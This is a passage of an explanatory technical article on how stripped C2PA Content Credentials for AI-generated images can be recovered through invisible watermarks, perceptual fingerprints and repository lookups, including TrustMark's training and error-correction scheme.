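# Recovering the stripped metadata of AI-generated images with invisible watermarks and hash lookup

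## What is lost when an image's metadata is stripped, and what could bring it back?

Image formats such as JPEG and PNG can store metadata alongside the pixels, and cameras and photo agencies have used it for decades to record dates, captions and credits. Makers of AI image generators now add a newer kind of metadata, a digitally signed record of where an image came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed the record's format. The coalition formed in 2021 to merge an Adobe-led project with one led by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and three partner agencies. C2PA calls the record a manifest, and companies market it as Content Credentials.

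The manifest is stored in the image file but separately from the pixels, so a program that re-saves the image can drop the manifest, and many do. If an online database holds a copy, software might still find it using an invisible watermark, which is an identifier the generator may have hidden in the pixels, or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the image's appearance.

### From the generator to the reader's screen

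When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, such as one of a flooded high street, OpenAI attaches a C2PA manifest to the image and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. The manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025).

An assertion is a statement about the image. C2PA defines twenty standard assertions and requires two of them, the actions assertion and the hard binding. The actions assertion lists what the signer says happened to the file. For the flood picture, it would contain the action "created", with a field that marks the source as a generative model. The hard binding is a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to this file. Other assertions, such as a thumbnail, are optional.

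The claim lists each assertion with its hash, and OpenAI's software signs this list with a private key. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they then change the claim to match, the signature fails. Anyone with the matching public key can run these checks using a program called a validator, which also checks that the signer's certificate chains to an issuer on a trust list. If every check passes, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA expressly does not judge whether the record's statements are true.

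Manifests can also contain other manifests. If the user opens the flood picture in an editor that supports C2PA and adds a photo of a stranded bus, the editor writes a new manifest with a new hard binding and includes the old manifest as an "ingredient", creating something like a family tree. In C2PA, ingredients can be parents (the flood picture), components (the bus photo) or inputs. Inputs can include the prompt, though OpenAI says its own signals contain no details of prompts. A validator can test only the newest manifest's hard binding against the file, because the ingredients' own files are usually absent. The editor therefore validates each ingredient when adding it and records the result.

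When the user posts the picture, the platform's software typically makes smaller, more heavily compressed versions. Unless that software handles manifests, the new files contain little besides pixels. The user still has the complete file, but readers receive a copy without the manifest. A reader who runs a validator on that copy finds nothing and can't tell whether a manifest ever existed. She also shouldn't conclude much from its absence, because Content Credentials are generally opt-in. The NSA sheet warns that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the tools to add it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such media.

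### Signed records and plain metadata fields

The older kinds of metadata can carry some of the same information. Exif fields usually come from the camera, and IPTC fields from the press industry; XMP is a common container for both. None of them needs a signature, so anyone can edit them easily, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. A person can type "AI-generated" into the fields of a real photograph, or delete the words from a synthetic one, without leaving a trace.

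C2PA advises generators to let the hard binding cover these fields too, which makes later tampering visible but doesn't mean the signer vouches for their contents. For example, under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), the signer is not responsible for the accuracy of a GPS location in the Exif data, even if the hash covers it. A signer who wants to vouch for the location has to copy it into an assertion.

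IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Meta AI marks its images with a "digital source type" field in plain XMP, while OpenAI and Google Gemini state the source type inside C2PA metadata. A reader can trace the C2PA statement to a signer, but software that discards all metadata removes both kinds of label.

### Two kinds of hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. The hard binding uses a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Flipping one bit of the file gives every output bit a roughly even chance of flipping, so on average 128 of the 256 bits change, give or take about eight. Two unrelated files also differ in about 128 bits, so the hashes don't show how similar two different files are. Cryptographic hash functions are designed this way because if small changes to a file produced small changes in its hash,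 a forger could adjust a fake step by step until the hashes matched.

A cryptographic hash is excellent for verifying that an image is unchanged, but useless for finding one that has changed at all. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, rule it out as a lookup key for this reason, since sharing normally resizes and recompresses images.

A perceptual hash, by contrast, changes little when the image changes little. In a very simple version, software shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. Recompression shifts each square's brightness only slightly, so it is likely to flip only the bits of squares that were already close to the average. A recompressed copy's code might differ from the original's in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture's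 would differ in around thirty. Software can therefore count a stored code as a match if it differs by no more than a chosen number of bits.

Working systems are more elaborate. Collomosse and Parsons, who built theirs at Adobe, trained a neural network to give similar codes to resized and degraded copies of an image and different codes to editorially altered ones, so that a doctored picture would not be matched to the original's record. Tolerating some changes still means that two different images can end up with similar codes. C2PA's specification gives a fingerprint as an example of a content identifier that is "not statistically unique".

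### Three ways to lose a manifest

"Stripping" covers several different events, and they do unequal damage.

The mildest case is the removal of the manifest alone, which leaves every byte covered by the hard binding's hash in place. The hash can't cover the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash, so the software that computes it skips those bytes. (The specification allows only the manifest and some padding in the skipped range, and a validator must reject the file if it finds anything else there.) If the flood picture loses only its manifest, putting a stored copy back in the same place restores the original file bit for bit, and the hard binding validates.

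In practice, an image can easily fall outside this clean case. A tool that removes "all metadata" also removes the Exif and XMP fields. If the generator followed C2PA's advice to include those fields in the hash, the hard binding fails even though no pixel has changed.

Re-encoding breaks the hard binding. When a platform saves a picture at a different size or quality, it writes new bytes, even if the two versions look identical. C2PA calls the result a rendition, and under its specification a hard binding matches neither renditions nor derived works. A recovered manifest is still genuine and its signature still validates, but it contains the hash of a file the reader does not have. The mismatch does not show whether someone changed the image or the lookup returned the wrong manifest, and the specification requires the validator to reject the manifest in either case. So for an ordinary image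 on social media, recovery can return the whole record without cryptographic proof that the record belongs to that image, and some weaker link has to connect the two.

Cropping, editing and screenshots also break the hard binding, and they may change what the picture shows. A screenshot is a new file that the phone writes from its display, at the display's resolution and perhaps with the app's buttons around the edge, so it keeps nothing of the original file's structure. A cryptographic hash check fails in the same way after any of these changes as it does after a slight drop in JPEG quality, but what changed can matter a good deal to the reader. If someone crops a dry side street out of the flood picture, the recovered manifest still describes the uncropped scene, and she has to notice the difference herself.

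An edit need not erase an image's provenance information if the editing program supports C2PA, because the program adds its own manifest. If someone crops an image in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the history has no entry for the crop, but according to C2PA, the new signer implicitly attests to it.

### Two keys to a stored copy

C2PA allows a manifest to be stored outside the image file, with its web address in an XMP field or in the header that a web server sends with the image. But a platform that strips the metadata from its copy removes the XMP field too, and the header comes from the original website. The picture is the only thing the platform can be relied on to keep, so the key used to find the manifest has to come from the picture. C2PA calls such a key a soft binding. A manifest has exactly one hard binding and may have any number of soft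 bindings, which must never replace the hard one.

A watermark is a soft binding that the generator adds to the image. It changes the pixels too slightly to see, in a pattern that a decoder can later read as a string of bits, called the payload. In typical designs the payload is a few hundred bits at most, far too few to hold a manifest, so it carries an identifier instead. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes a procedure in which software first watermarks the image, then computes a fingerprint, adds both identifiers to the manifest and signs it, and finally embeds the manifest in the file and stores a copy online. The watermark has to come before the signature because adding it afterwards would change the pixels and break the hard binding.

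A fingerprint adds nothing to the image, so there is nothing to remove, but it also gives no sign that a record exists. Collomosse and Parsons object, on grounds of scale and privacy, that a browser relying on fingerprints would have to send a query for every picture without metadata, most of which never had any. With a watermark, the software can detect when a lookup is worth making.

Both keys work only if someone stored a copy of the manifest in a repository, under that key, before the manifest was lost. C2PA notes that the repository does not have to store the image itself. Without a stored copy, a decoder may read a watermark perfectly and get a number that matches no manifest. Fingerprints can be registered later, by anyone who still holds an intact file, whereas nobody can add a watermark to copies already in circulation. C2PA calls a manifest that can be recovered this way a Durable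 Content Credential. Registration is optional, and the Content Authenticity Initiative gives the example of a photojournalist who puts privacy first and prefers to keep nothing about the pictures on anyone's server.

### Recovering a record and detecting an AI image

A watermark can also just mark an image as the output of some company's tools. People easily confuse this with recovery, but a detector reports only that the mark is present, and there is no record to fetch.

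According to OpenAI, if the flood picture has lost its manifest but its SynthID watermark is still readable, the company's public checking tool reports that an OpenAI product likely processed the image. The tool does not identify the image's author or purpose. It also cannot distinguish a wholly synthetic flood from a real photograph that someone uploaded to have the sky brightened, since either may carry the watermark. A manifest could distinguish them by recording the edit as an action and listing the original photograph as a parent. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says it uses both metadata and watermarks because metadata can provide more information than a watermark alone.

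Adobe takes the other approach with its image generator, Firefly. Collomosse and Parsons report that it fingerprints many millions of Firefly images a day so that it can recover their Content Credentials after stripping. Young and colleagues rank the possible results by confidence. They rate a valid manifest recovered through a watermark identifier as high-confidence and fit to show to the public, and a watermark without a manifest as low-confidence. They also rate fingerprint matches as low-confidence, useful as an aid to human investigators, so on their view the choice of lookup key matters as much as the existence of a stored copy.

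An empty result means little under either approach. OpenAI notes that the image may predate the signals or come from an unsupported model, or that compression and cropping may have degraded the watermark. A search for a manifest can also fail because nobody registered the manifest.

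## How does a lookup turn a stripped image back into a signed record?

Suppose the flood picture comes from a company that watermarks its images and stores their manifests for later recovery. Months after publication, a reader's browser has to find the manifest from a re-encoded copy, with no metadata to show who made the picture or where the manifest is.

C2PA has standardised parts of this process so one browser can handle many companies' watermarks. It defines an assertion that describes the watermark or fingerprint, keeps a list of approved algorithms, and specifies a web interface for querying repositories. Digimarc, which sells watermarking technology, says the aim is to let vendors compete while keeping their systems interoperable.

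### What the signer does at publication

The software first picks a number, for instance at random, to serve as the identifier in the watermark. It can't compute the identifier from the finished manifest, because the manifest contains a hash of the watermarked file, which doesn't exist until the watermark is in place. The repository later records which manifest the number identifies. The manifest also has its own longer identifier, which the watermark doesn't need to carry.

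Once the watermark is in the pixels, the software computes the fingerprint and writes the watermark's payload and the fingerprint into the manifest as soft-binding assertions. Each assertion names an algorithm and its version and contains one or more blocks. In Google's code for the assertion, which follows version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, every block must have a value and a scope. The value is the payload or the fingerprint, in the algorithm's format. The scope is the part of the content that the value covers, such as a few seconds of a video.

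The software also records the watermarking as an action in the manifest. C2PA defines a specific action for a watermark that serves as a soft binding, and a validator must reject a claim that includes this action if the manifest has no soft-binding assertion.

Copying the watermark's identifier into the manifest lets the verifier catch filing errors. If the repository has stored a manifest under the wrong identifier, the identifier in the signed assertion won't match the one in the pixels. If the repository loses its index, the operator can rebuild it from the identifiers in the stored manifests.

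After signing the manifest, the software uploads a copy to a repository. C2PA's web interface covers only searching and fetching, so each repository sets its own upload procedure.

A signer can also add a watermark to an image that already has a manifest. C2PA gives the example of a photojournalist who runs a finished photo through a watermarking company's tool. Adding the watermark breaks the existing hard binding, so the tool has to sign another manifest for the new version.

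### What the browser does at lookup

When the reader comes across the flood picture on social media, her browser finds no manifest and runs a watermark decoder on the pixels. Suppose the decoder returns six bytes that happen to spell FLOOD1. (A real identifier would probably look random.) A web address can't contain arbitrary bytes, so the browser converts them to a text format called base64, which gives RkxPT0Qx. It sends this to a repository along with the name of the watermark algorithm. In simplified form, and with made-up names, the request is:

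```
GET /matches/byBinding?alg=example.watermark.1&value=RkxPT0Qx
```

The repository finds the value in its index and returns a list of matches, in this case just one:

```
{
  "matches": [
    { "manifestId": "urn:c2pa:3B7E0C52-91AD-4F06-8E2D-6A4C17F0D9B3" }
  ]
}
```

The browser then requests the manifest itself:

```
GET /manifests/urn:c2pa:3B7E0C52-91AD-4F06-8E2D-6A4C17F0D9B3
```

This time the response is a binary file. By default it contains the flood picture's newest manifest and those of its ingredients, but the browser can request only the newest.

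The search and the download are separate, so different organisations can run them. C2PA lets each match include the address of another service that holds the manifest. A match can also include a similarity score from 0 to 100, which is mostly useful for fingerprints because a fingerprint search may return several candidates. The service returns at most ten matches unless the browser sets a different limit.

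Once the browser has the record, it starts by checking the signature and certificate, as it would for an embedded manifest. The results don't depend on where the manifest was stored, so the reader doesn't have to trust the repository to have left the record unaltered.

An old record can fail validation because signing certificates expire. Under C2PA's rules, the expiry does not invalidate the manifest if a trusted timestamp shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid. Without such a timestamp, a validator must reject the manifest once the certificate has expired. A signer who expects people to look up an image years later therefore needs to timestamp the manifest as well as store it.

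Next, the browser tests the hard binding, which fails because the platform re-encoded the image. C2PA's specification requires validators to reject a manifest whose hard binding doesn't match, which is hard to reconcile with one of C2PA's own recovery examples. In that example, a browser displays the manifest of an AI-generated picture after someone has taken a screenshot of it, and the screenshot would fail the same test. Software that follows the example has to disregard the hash mismatch and find other evidence that the manifest belongs to the picture.

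The fingerprint can provide evidence that the record belongs to the picture. The manifest contains the fingerprint that the company computed at publication, and the signature covers it. The browser computes a fingerprint from the picture on the screen and compares the two, which should be close. If someone had copied the watermark onto a photograph of a football match, the fingerprints would be far apart, and the browser should not present the record as the photograph's own. C2PA treats this comparison as optional and describes it as a way to mitigate the copying of watermarks, though it may not stop a determined forger.

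A recovered manifest can also go back into a file. C2PA describes a publisher whose older production software strips manifests. The publisher watermarks each incoming photo, stores its manifest in an internal repository and looks the manifest up again at the end of production. The last program then adds the recovered manifest to a new one as an ingredient. Since version 2.2 of the specification, the ingredient assertion has had fields to record that a manifest was recovered through a soft binding, so later readers can see that the history includes this weaker link.

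### Queries by binding, by content and by reference

In the example, the browser extracted the key itself and sent only that, which C2PA calls a query by binding. Version 1.1.0 of the web interface, the Soft Binding Resolution API, accompanies version 2.3 of the specification and offers two other kinds of query. All three return the same list of matches.

| Query | What the software sends | When it is useful |
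|---|---|---|
| By binding | The algorithm's name and the payload or fingerprint | The software can extract the key itself |
| By content | The image file | Only the service can extract the key |
| By reference | A web address for the file, and the file's size | The file is too large to upload |

A query by binding usually fits into a web address, as in the example. If the value is too long, as some fingerprints are, the software sends it in the request body instead.

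With a query by content, the software uploads the whole image and the service extracts the key. The software may specify an algorithm and may add a second key as a hint. This query suits a company that prefers to keep its decoder private, but it gives the service the image itself, whereas a query by binding gives it only an identifier or a fingerprint.

In a query by reference, the service downloads the file from an address that the software supplies. This query is optional, and version 1.0.0 of the API did not have it. C2PA recommends it only for files too large to upload, such as long videos, and warns that attackers could exploit it, for instance by submitting an address inside the service's own network to reach machines that are closed to outsiders. C2PA therefore wants the service to refuse files that are larger than the stated size or of the wrong type, and to accept only encrypted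 connections. The request can also restrict the search to one region of the image.

Searches and downloads require an access token. In version 1.1.0, the software obtains the token with its own credentials, so the reader doesn't have to log in. However, a repository's operator can decide whose software may search it. Software doesn't need a token to look up which algorithms a service supports.

The API also distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. It returns a successful response with no matches if the repository has no manifest under the key, and an error code if the service breaks down. After an error, the reader still doesn't know whether the repository has a manifest for the image, so a browser that displayed "no record found" would mislead her.

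### Finding the right decoder and the right repository

The example left out how the browser chooses a decoder and a repository. The soft-binding assertion names the watermark algorithm, but it was stripped along with the rest of the manifest. The browser has to work out from the pixels alone which decoder to run, and then which repository to query.

Recovery under C2PA begins with its algorithm list, a register of the watermarking and fingerprinting technologies that software can use. Each entry gives the algorithm a unique name and details that help other developers support it. Developers who want others to be able to refer to their algorithm must apply to have it added. Although the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* says the specification requires soft bindings to use an approved algorithm, C2PA says only that the algorithm "should" be on the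 list, which in technical standards is a recommendation. A company can thus use an unlisted watermark and still comply, but other companies' browsers are unlikely to look for it.

A browser can run the decoders on the list one after another until one returns a payload. This is manageable with a few algorithms, but each added decoder means more work for every image on a page and another chance to read a payload where there is none. If a company keeps its decoder private, the browser has to send the image to that company and wait for the result.

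The Content Authenticity Initiative's 2025 proposal would replace this trial and error with a second watermark, a "signpost", that identifies the first. Every browser would include the signpost's decoder and use its output to choose which decoder to run next. A signpost can be small, since sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 algorithms. But the image then has to carry two watermarks that don't interfere with each other. If re-encoding destroys the signpost, the browser has to try decoders in turn again, even if the main watermark is intact.

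Sometimes the algorithm also determines which repository to query. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes this for TrustMark, an open-source watermark. Software reads the identifier with TrustMark, then retrieves the manifest's identifier from Adobe's store. But other organisations can also use TrustMark and keep their manifests elsewhere, so a TrustMark identifier alone doesn't show whose repository holds the record.

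The browser could query several repositories. In one of C2PA's examples, the reader has set her software to query well-known ones automatically, such as those of major news organisations and watermarking companies. This works for large publishers, but a local newspaper's repository is unlikely to be among those queried.

Collomosse and Parsons instead use a distributed ledger, a database that many organisations hold copies of and update together, so that no single one controls it. C2PA describes an optional scheme of this kind. Each entry in the ledger pairs a soft-binding value with the address of a service that can resolve it. When the company publishes the flood picture, its software adds an entry that links FLOOD1 to the company's chosen repository. The reader's browser later looks up FLOOD1 in the ledger, gets the repository's address and continues with the requests shown above. If the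 signer has also put the manifest's identifier in the ledger, the browser can skip the search and fetch the manifest directly.

Implementers store the pairs on the ledger in different ways. Some keep them in a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, while others have the contract write them to the ledger's event log. C2PA requires the contract to have a function that describes its format, so that the browser knows how to read the pairs. The contract's address can go in the algorithm's entry on the approved list, so a browser that knows the algorithm can also find the ledger.

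A ledger of this kind can find a record only by its exact key. This works for watermarks, because successful decoding gives the same identifier from every copy. Fingerprints can differ slightly between copies, so fingerprint searches still need a service that can find close matches.

C2PA does not require a ledger. It says Content Credentials don't rely on blockchain technology, and that it chose established cryptographic methods partly to avoid blockchain's complexity and scaling problems. Some of its members have nevertheless built blockchain systems for storing and distributing manifests.

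### Central and federated repositories

A single worldwide repository would make lookups simpler. Browsers would need only one address, and the operator could ensure that no two images received the same identifier. However, the operator would see every query and could refuse to store or return a record. An outage would also stop recovery for everyone.

In a federated system, signers choose among many repositories, and an outage affects only some of the manifests. But someone has to maintain the directory that connects identifiers to repositories, and organisations that share a watermark algorithm have to avoid issuing the same identifier twice. The directory can also be wrong or out of date, so a browser should check the signature and fingerprint of any manifest it fetches, even if the address came from a hard-to-alter ledger.

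A ledger does not replace the repositories, because it holds only addresses, not manifests. If the flood picture's repository is offline, the browser can read the watermark and find the address but can't fetch the record. C2PA has an error code, "manifest.inaccessible", for a manifest that should be at a remote location but is missing or out of reach. A reader who sees this code knows that the picture probably has a record and that it may be worth trying again, which she wouldn't know from an empty result.

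If the repository closes permanently, the watermark remains in every copy of the picture but no longer leads to a manifest. Nobody can change the copies already in circulation to point to a new address. Another organisation could take over the collection, because a manifest's signature is valid wherever the manifest is stored, and the soft-binding assertions would let the new operator rebuild the index. But it would have to obtain the manifests before they disappeared, and browsers would need the new address. A signer can reduce the risk by storing the manifest in several repositories from the start, and C2PA's ledger format lets one key point to more than one service.

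### Why the watermark starts the lookup and the fingerprint checks it

C2PA allows software to start a lookup with either a watermark or a fingerprint. Collomosse and Parsons describe a design that combines metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting, which they call the three pillars of provenance. In their design, software uses the watermark to find the stripped metadata and the fingerprint to confirm that the record belongs to the image.

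A fingerprint makes a poor trigger because every image has one, even a holiday snapshot that never had a manifest. If the search finds nothing, the browser can't tell whether the image never had a record or had one that the search missed. A watermark is present only if someone put it there, so if the browser reads one that serves as a soft binding and the lookup fails, it can tell the reader that a record probably existed.

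The watermark is a poor check on whether a manifest belongs to a picture, because the identifier FLOOD1 does not depend on what the picture shows. If someone copied the watermark into the football photograph, a decoder would still read FLOOD1, and the repository would return a genuine, correctly signed manifest for the wrong picture. Comparing fingerprints can reveal the mismatch.

This order also works with less precise fingerprints, because confirming a record takes far fewer comparisons than searching for one. Suppose the fingerprints of two unrelated images match by chance once in a hundred million comparisons. If the watermark has already identified one manifest, the browser makes a single comparison, and a chance match is very unlikely. If the browser instead searches a billion stored fingerprints, it can expect about ten wrong matches per query.

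This design depends on a readable watermark. If the watermark is gone, a browser that starts a lookup only after detecting one will never search, even if the repository holds a matching fingerprint. Software can offer a fingerprint search as a fallback, perhaps only when the reader asks for it, but it then has no second key to confirm the result.

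## How does an invisible watermark carry an identifier?

The lookup for the flood picture began when a decoder read FLOOD1 from a re-encoded copy. Hiding bits in an image is easy if nobody processes the image afterwards. For example, a program can overwrite the last binary digit of each brightness value, which changes the value by at most one level in 256. But JPEG compression scrambles those digits because it saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. A watermark used for recovery therefore has to be too faint to see but still survive this kind of compression.

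Older methods relied on hand-designed patterns. Most newer ones train two neural networks together, one to write the bits and one to read them. TrustMark (Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse, 2023), which Adobe's lookup service uses, works this way.

### Writing and reading the bits

TrustMark's writing network, the embedder, only accepts images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the software first makes a small copy of the picture. The embedder takes this copy and a string of bits and produces a second small picture, which looks the same but contains the mark. The software subtracts the first small picture from the second. What remains is the residual, a faint pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels. The software enlarges the residual to the original picture's size and adds it to the original pixels:

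$$y = x + \lambda r$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *r* is the enlarged residual, *y* is the marked picture, and λ is a strength setting, normally 1. The picture keeps its fine detail because the software enlarges only the residual.

The extractor, the network that reads the watermark, works on a small copy of the image the browser has found. It outputs 100 numbers, and the software turns each into a 0 or a 1. The extractor needs neither the original image nor a secret key, so anyone with the software can read a TrustMark watermark.

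The residual can be faint because the embedder can spread each bit over many brightness values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 of them, or nearly 2,000 for each of the 100 bits. Recompression raises some values and lowers others, and over thousands of values much of this cancels out, while the traces of the mark add up. The networks learn the pattern during training.

### Training on damaged pictures

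In each training step, the embedder hides random bits in a picture, the software damages the marked picture, and the extractor tries to read the bits. Bui and colleagues simulate 18 kinds of damage. Every picture goes through random flipping, cropping and resizing, plus two of the other fifteen, which include JPEG compression, blur, noise and colour shifts. The software then calculates a score called the loss and adjusts both networks to lower it:

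$$L_{total} = \alpha\, L_{quality}(x, y) + L_{recovery}(w, \bar{w})$$

The recovery loss compares the true bits *w* with the extractor's estimates *w̄*, which lie between 0 and 1. For each bit it is

$$-\left[\,w \log \bar{w} + (1-w)\log(1-\bar{w})\,\right]$$

If the true bit is 1, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.1, an undecided 0.5 costs 0.7, and a confidently wrong 0.1 costs 2.3. The quality loss measures how far the marked picture departs from the original, and α sets how much that matters compared with reading the bits. It has four terms:

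$$L_{quality} = 1.5\,L_{YUV} + L_{LPIPS} + 1.5\,L_{FFL} + L_{GAN}$$

The first term is the average squared difference in brightness and colour between the pictures. LPIPS compares them using features from another neural network, and is meant to better match human perception. FFL compares their frequency spectra, meaning the balance of coarse and fine detail. The GAN term comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones and so penalises anything that makes the mark detectable.

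Training improves the embedder by tracing each misread bit back through the damage, to the pixels that caused the error. This requires the damaged image to change smoothly when the pixels change slightly, but JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its output jumps. TrustMark trains with a smooth imitation of JPEG. PixelSeal, a newer watermark from Meta, applies real JPEG compression but calculates the adjustments to the embedder as if the compression had changed nothing (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Pixel Seal*).

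The two halves of the loss conflict. The easiest way to get a perfect quality score is to add no watermark, and training can get stuck doing that. When Souček and colleagues added a squared-difference term with full weight to PixelSeal's loss, the extractor never got more than 50% of the bits right, which is no better than guessing.

Developers therefore train the networks to convey the bits first and to hide them later. Bui and colleagues start with α at 0.05 and a single batch of pictures. Once the extractor gets 90% of the bits right, they add the rest of the pictures, and at 95% they switch on the simulated damage. At 98% they add the discriminator and gradually raise α to 20 or more. PixelSeal's training likewise starts with a plainly visible mark, then fades it to a fifth of its initial strength. When Souček and colleagues tried starting at the final strength, the extractor again learned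 nothing.

### Visibility, capacity and robustness

Researchers usually report a watermark's visibility as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel difference in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. At 40 dB, a typical pixel value is off by about 2.5 levels out of 255, and every further 6 dB halves that error. Collomosse and Parsons say that creative professionals typically reject anything below 40 dB.

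A longer payload leaves fewer pixel values for each bit. When Bui and colleagues increased TrustMark's payload from 32 to 200 bits, PSNR fell by 7.5 dB and bit accuracy (the share of bits read correctly) fell by 11%. Training for robustness also lowers PSNR. TrustMark reached 53.2 dB when trained without simulated damage but only 40.2 dB when trained with severe damage, which means the residual was more than four times as strong.

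TrustMark users can choose how to balance invisibility against robustness. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ*, the software comes in four variants, including one called P, whose watermark is harder to see but less robust to severe damage. A decoder for one variant can't read the others, so a browser may have to try several. Users can also change the watermark's strength. The FAQ suggests that 70 to 80% is enough for most social platforms, while a mark that has to survive printing needs about 150%.

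PSNR can mislead because it averages over the whole picture. In tests by Souček and colleagues, an early version of Video Seal, another Meta watermark, had the highest PSNR of nine systems but left small but very visible blotches. People notice changes in a clear sky much more easily than along the edge of a roof. PixelSeal therefore multiplies its residual by a map of the picture, with high values around edges and low values in smooth areas. It also relies on a discriminator instead of pixel-by-pixel quality losses.

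### Why the payload is a key

In the mode discussed below, TrustMark's payload is 61 bits, or less than eight bytes. A common type of digital signature alone takes up 64 bytes, and a manifest must also include the signer's certificate, the hashes and the assertions.

Larger payloads exist, but they don't come close to solving the problem. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested several watermarks, including ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits (128 bytes), enough for a signature and a short sentence. On a set of small photographs, its decoder read only 79% of the bits correctly after ordinary JPEG compression.

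A watermark couldn't hold the finished manifest even with unlimited capacity, because the manifest contains a hash of the watermarked file. A short key avoids this problem, and the record it points to can be any length.

### Repairing flipped bits

The identifier must be recovered exactly, because one wrong bit leads to no manifest or to someone else's. TrustMark therefore uses some of its 100 bits for error correction, with a BCH (Bose–Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem) code.

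An example in the documentation of galois, a Python library for such codes, encodes seven bits as fifteen. The message 0110101 becomes 011010101111001, where the last eight bits are parity bits calculated from the first seven. Only 128 of the 32,768 possible fifteen-bit strings are valid, and any two valid strings differ in at least five places. If the first bit flips, the result differs from the correct string in one place and from every other valid string in at least four. The decoder can therefore correct the error by choosing the nearest valid string.

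TrustMark's BCH_5 mode does the same on a larger scale. The source code of Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2* includes this example of a complete 100-bit string, split here into its parts:

```
payload (61 bits)  1011011110011000111111000000011111011111011100000110110110111
parity  (35 bits)  00011001010110111101001101100001000
version  (4 bits)  0001
```

The payload and parity bits together form a 96-bit string, and any two valid strings differ in at least eleven places. If five bits flip, the damaged string is still closest to the correct one, because it differs from that string in five places and from any other valid string in at least six.

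The decoder runs five checks on the damaged string because it can't compare it with all 2⁶¹ valid ones. Each check produces a seven-bit result, which is why the mode needs 35 parity bits. For a valid string, all five results are zero. Every combination of up to five flipped bits gives a different set of results, so the decoder can calculate which bits are wrong and flip them back. In one of Adobe's tests, the first bit of the example arrives as 0 instead of 1, and the decoder restores the original payload.

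The version bits identify the mode, but the parity bits don't protect them. If decoding fails in the indicated mode, the software tries the other three.

With six or more flips, the decoder usually reports a corrupt watermark, but it can also change the string into a valid one with the wrong identifier. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, TrustMark's bit accuracy under severe damage averages over 96%, or about four flips in 100 bits. If each bit independently had a 4% chance of flipping, about one image in five would still have six or more flips among its 96 protected bits.

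### The risk that two images share a key

Software can pick TrustMark identifiers at random, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* describes. Companies then don't have to coordinate, but two images may receive the same identifier by chance.

The risk that two images share an identifier depends on the number of pairs of images. A billion images form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁶¹ (about 2.3 × 10¹⁸) chance of matching, so the expected number of colliding pairs is about 0.2. This number grows with the square of the number of images, so ten billion images would give about 22. A generator that makes ten million images a day would reach ten billion in less than three years.

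A few collisions are tolerable. If two manifests in the same repository share an identifier, a search returns both, and the browser can compare fingerprints to find the right one. An operator can also check that a new identifier is unused, though only among the manifests it knows about.

TrustMark's other modes divide the same 96 bits differently. Each extra flip that a mode can repair costs seven parity bits.

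| Mode | Payload bits | Parity bits | Flips repaired | Expected colliding pairs among a billion random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH_SUPER | 40 | 56 | 8 | 455,000 |
| BCH_5 | 61 | 35 | 5 | 0.2 |
| BCH_4 | 68 | 28 | 4 | 0.002 |
| BCH_3 | 75 | 21 | 3 | 0.00001 |

BCH_SUPER is a poor choice for random keys at this scale. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends it for signpost watermarks, where collisions don't matter because all images with the same main watermark algorithm share a number.

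### High accuracy without an exact key

PixelSeal carries 256 bits, which makes chance collisions practically impossible, but it has no error correction, so an exact lookup works only if the extractor reads every bit correctly.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this on 85 images, which they marked and then saved as JPEGs at quality 75. At PixelSeal's default strength, the extractor read 99.8% of the bits correctly but recovered the complete key from only 76.5% of the images. Over 256 bits, an error rate of 0.2% averages about one wrong bit for every two images. At a lower strength, bit accuracy was still 98.8%, but exact recovery fell to 31.8%. If the errors had been spread evenly at random, exact recovery would have been only about 5%, so some images must have had far more errors than others.

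TrustMark's P variant recovered keys more often even though it misread more bits. At reduced strength, its bit accuracy was 97.7%, and after error correction it returned the exact payload for 84.7% of the images.

The wrong bits hardly matter to someone who already knows which key to expect. Kazempourradi and colleagues accept a PixelSeal watermark if at least 167 of the 256 bits match the expected key, which random bits would do less than once in a million tries. Every image passed this test at both strengths. A newspaper could use the test to check whether a picture is a copy of one it published. But the reader's browser is still trying to find the flood picture's key, so it has no expected key to compare the bits with.

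Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a reader in this position needs either PixelSeal's default strength or an error-correcting code. The default strength alone looks inadequate, since it failed for nearly a quarter of the images. A repository could also compare the decoded bits with every key it holds and return the closest. The right key would usually differ in a few bits and an unrelated one in about 128, so the repository would be unlikely to return the wrong key even if it held a billion. However, this requires a similarity search, which a ledger can't perform.

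### Reading a small part of an image

Most watermark extractors return one result for the whole image. If someone cuts a bus out of a watermarked picture and pastes it into an unmarked photograph, the extractor may find nothing because the bus is too small a part of the new image.

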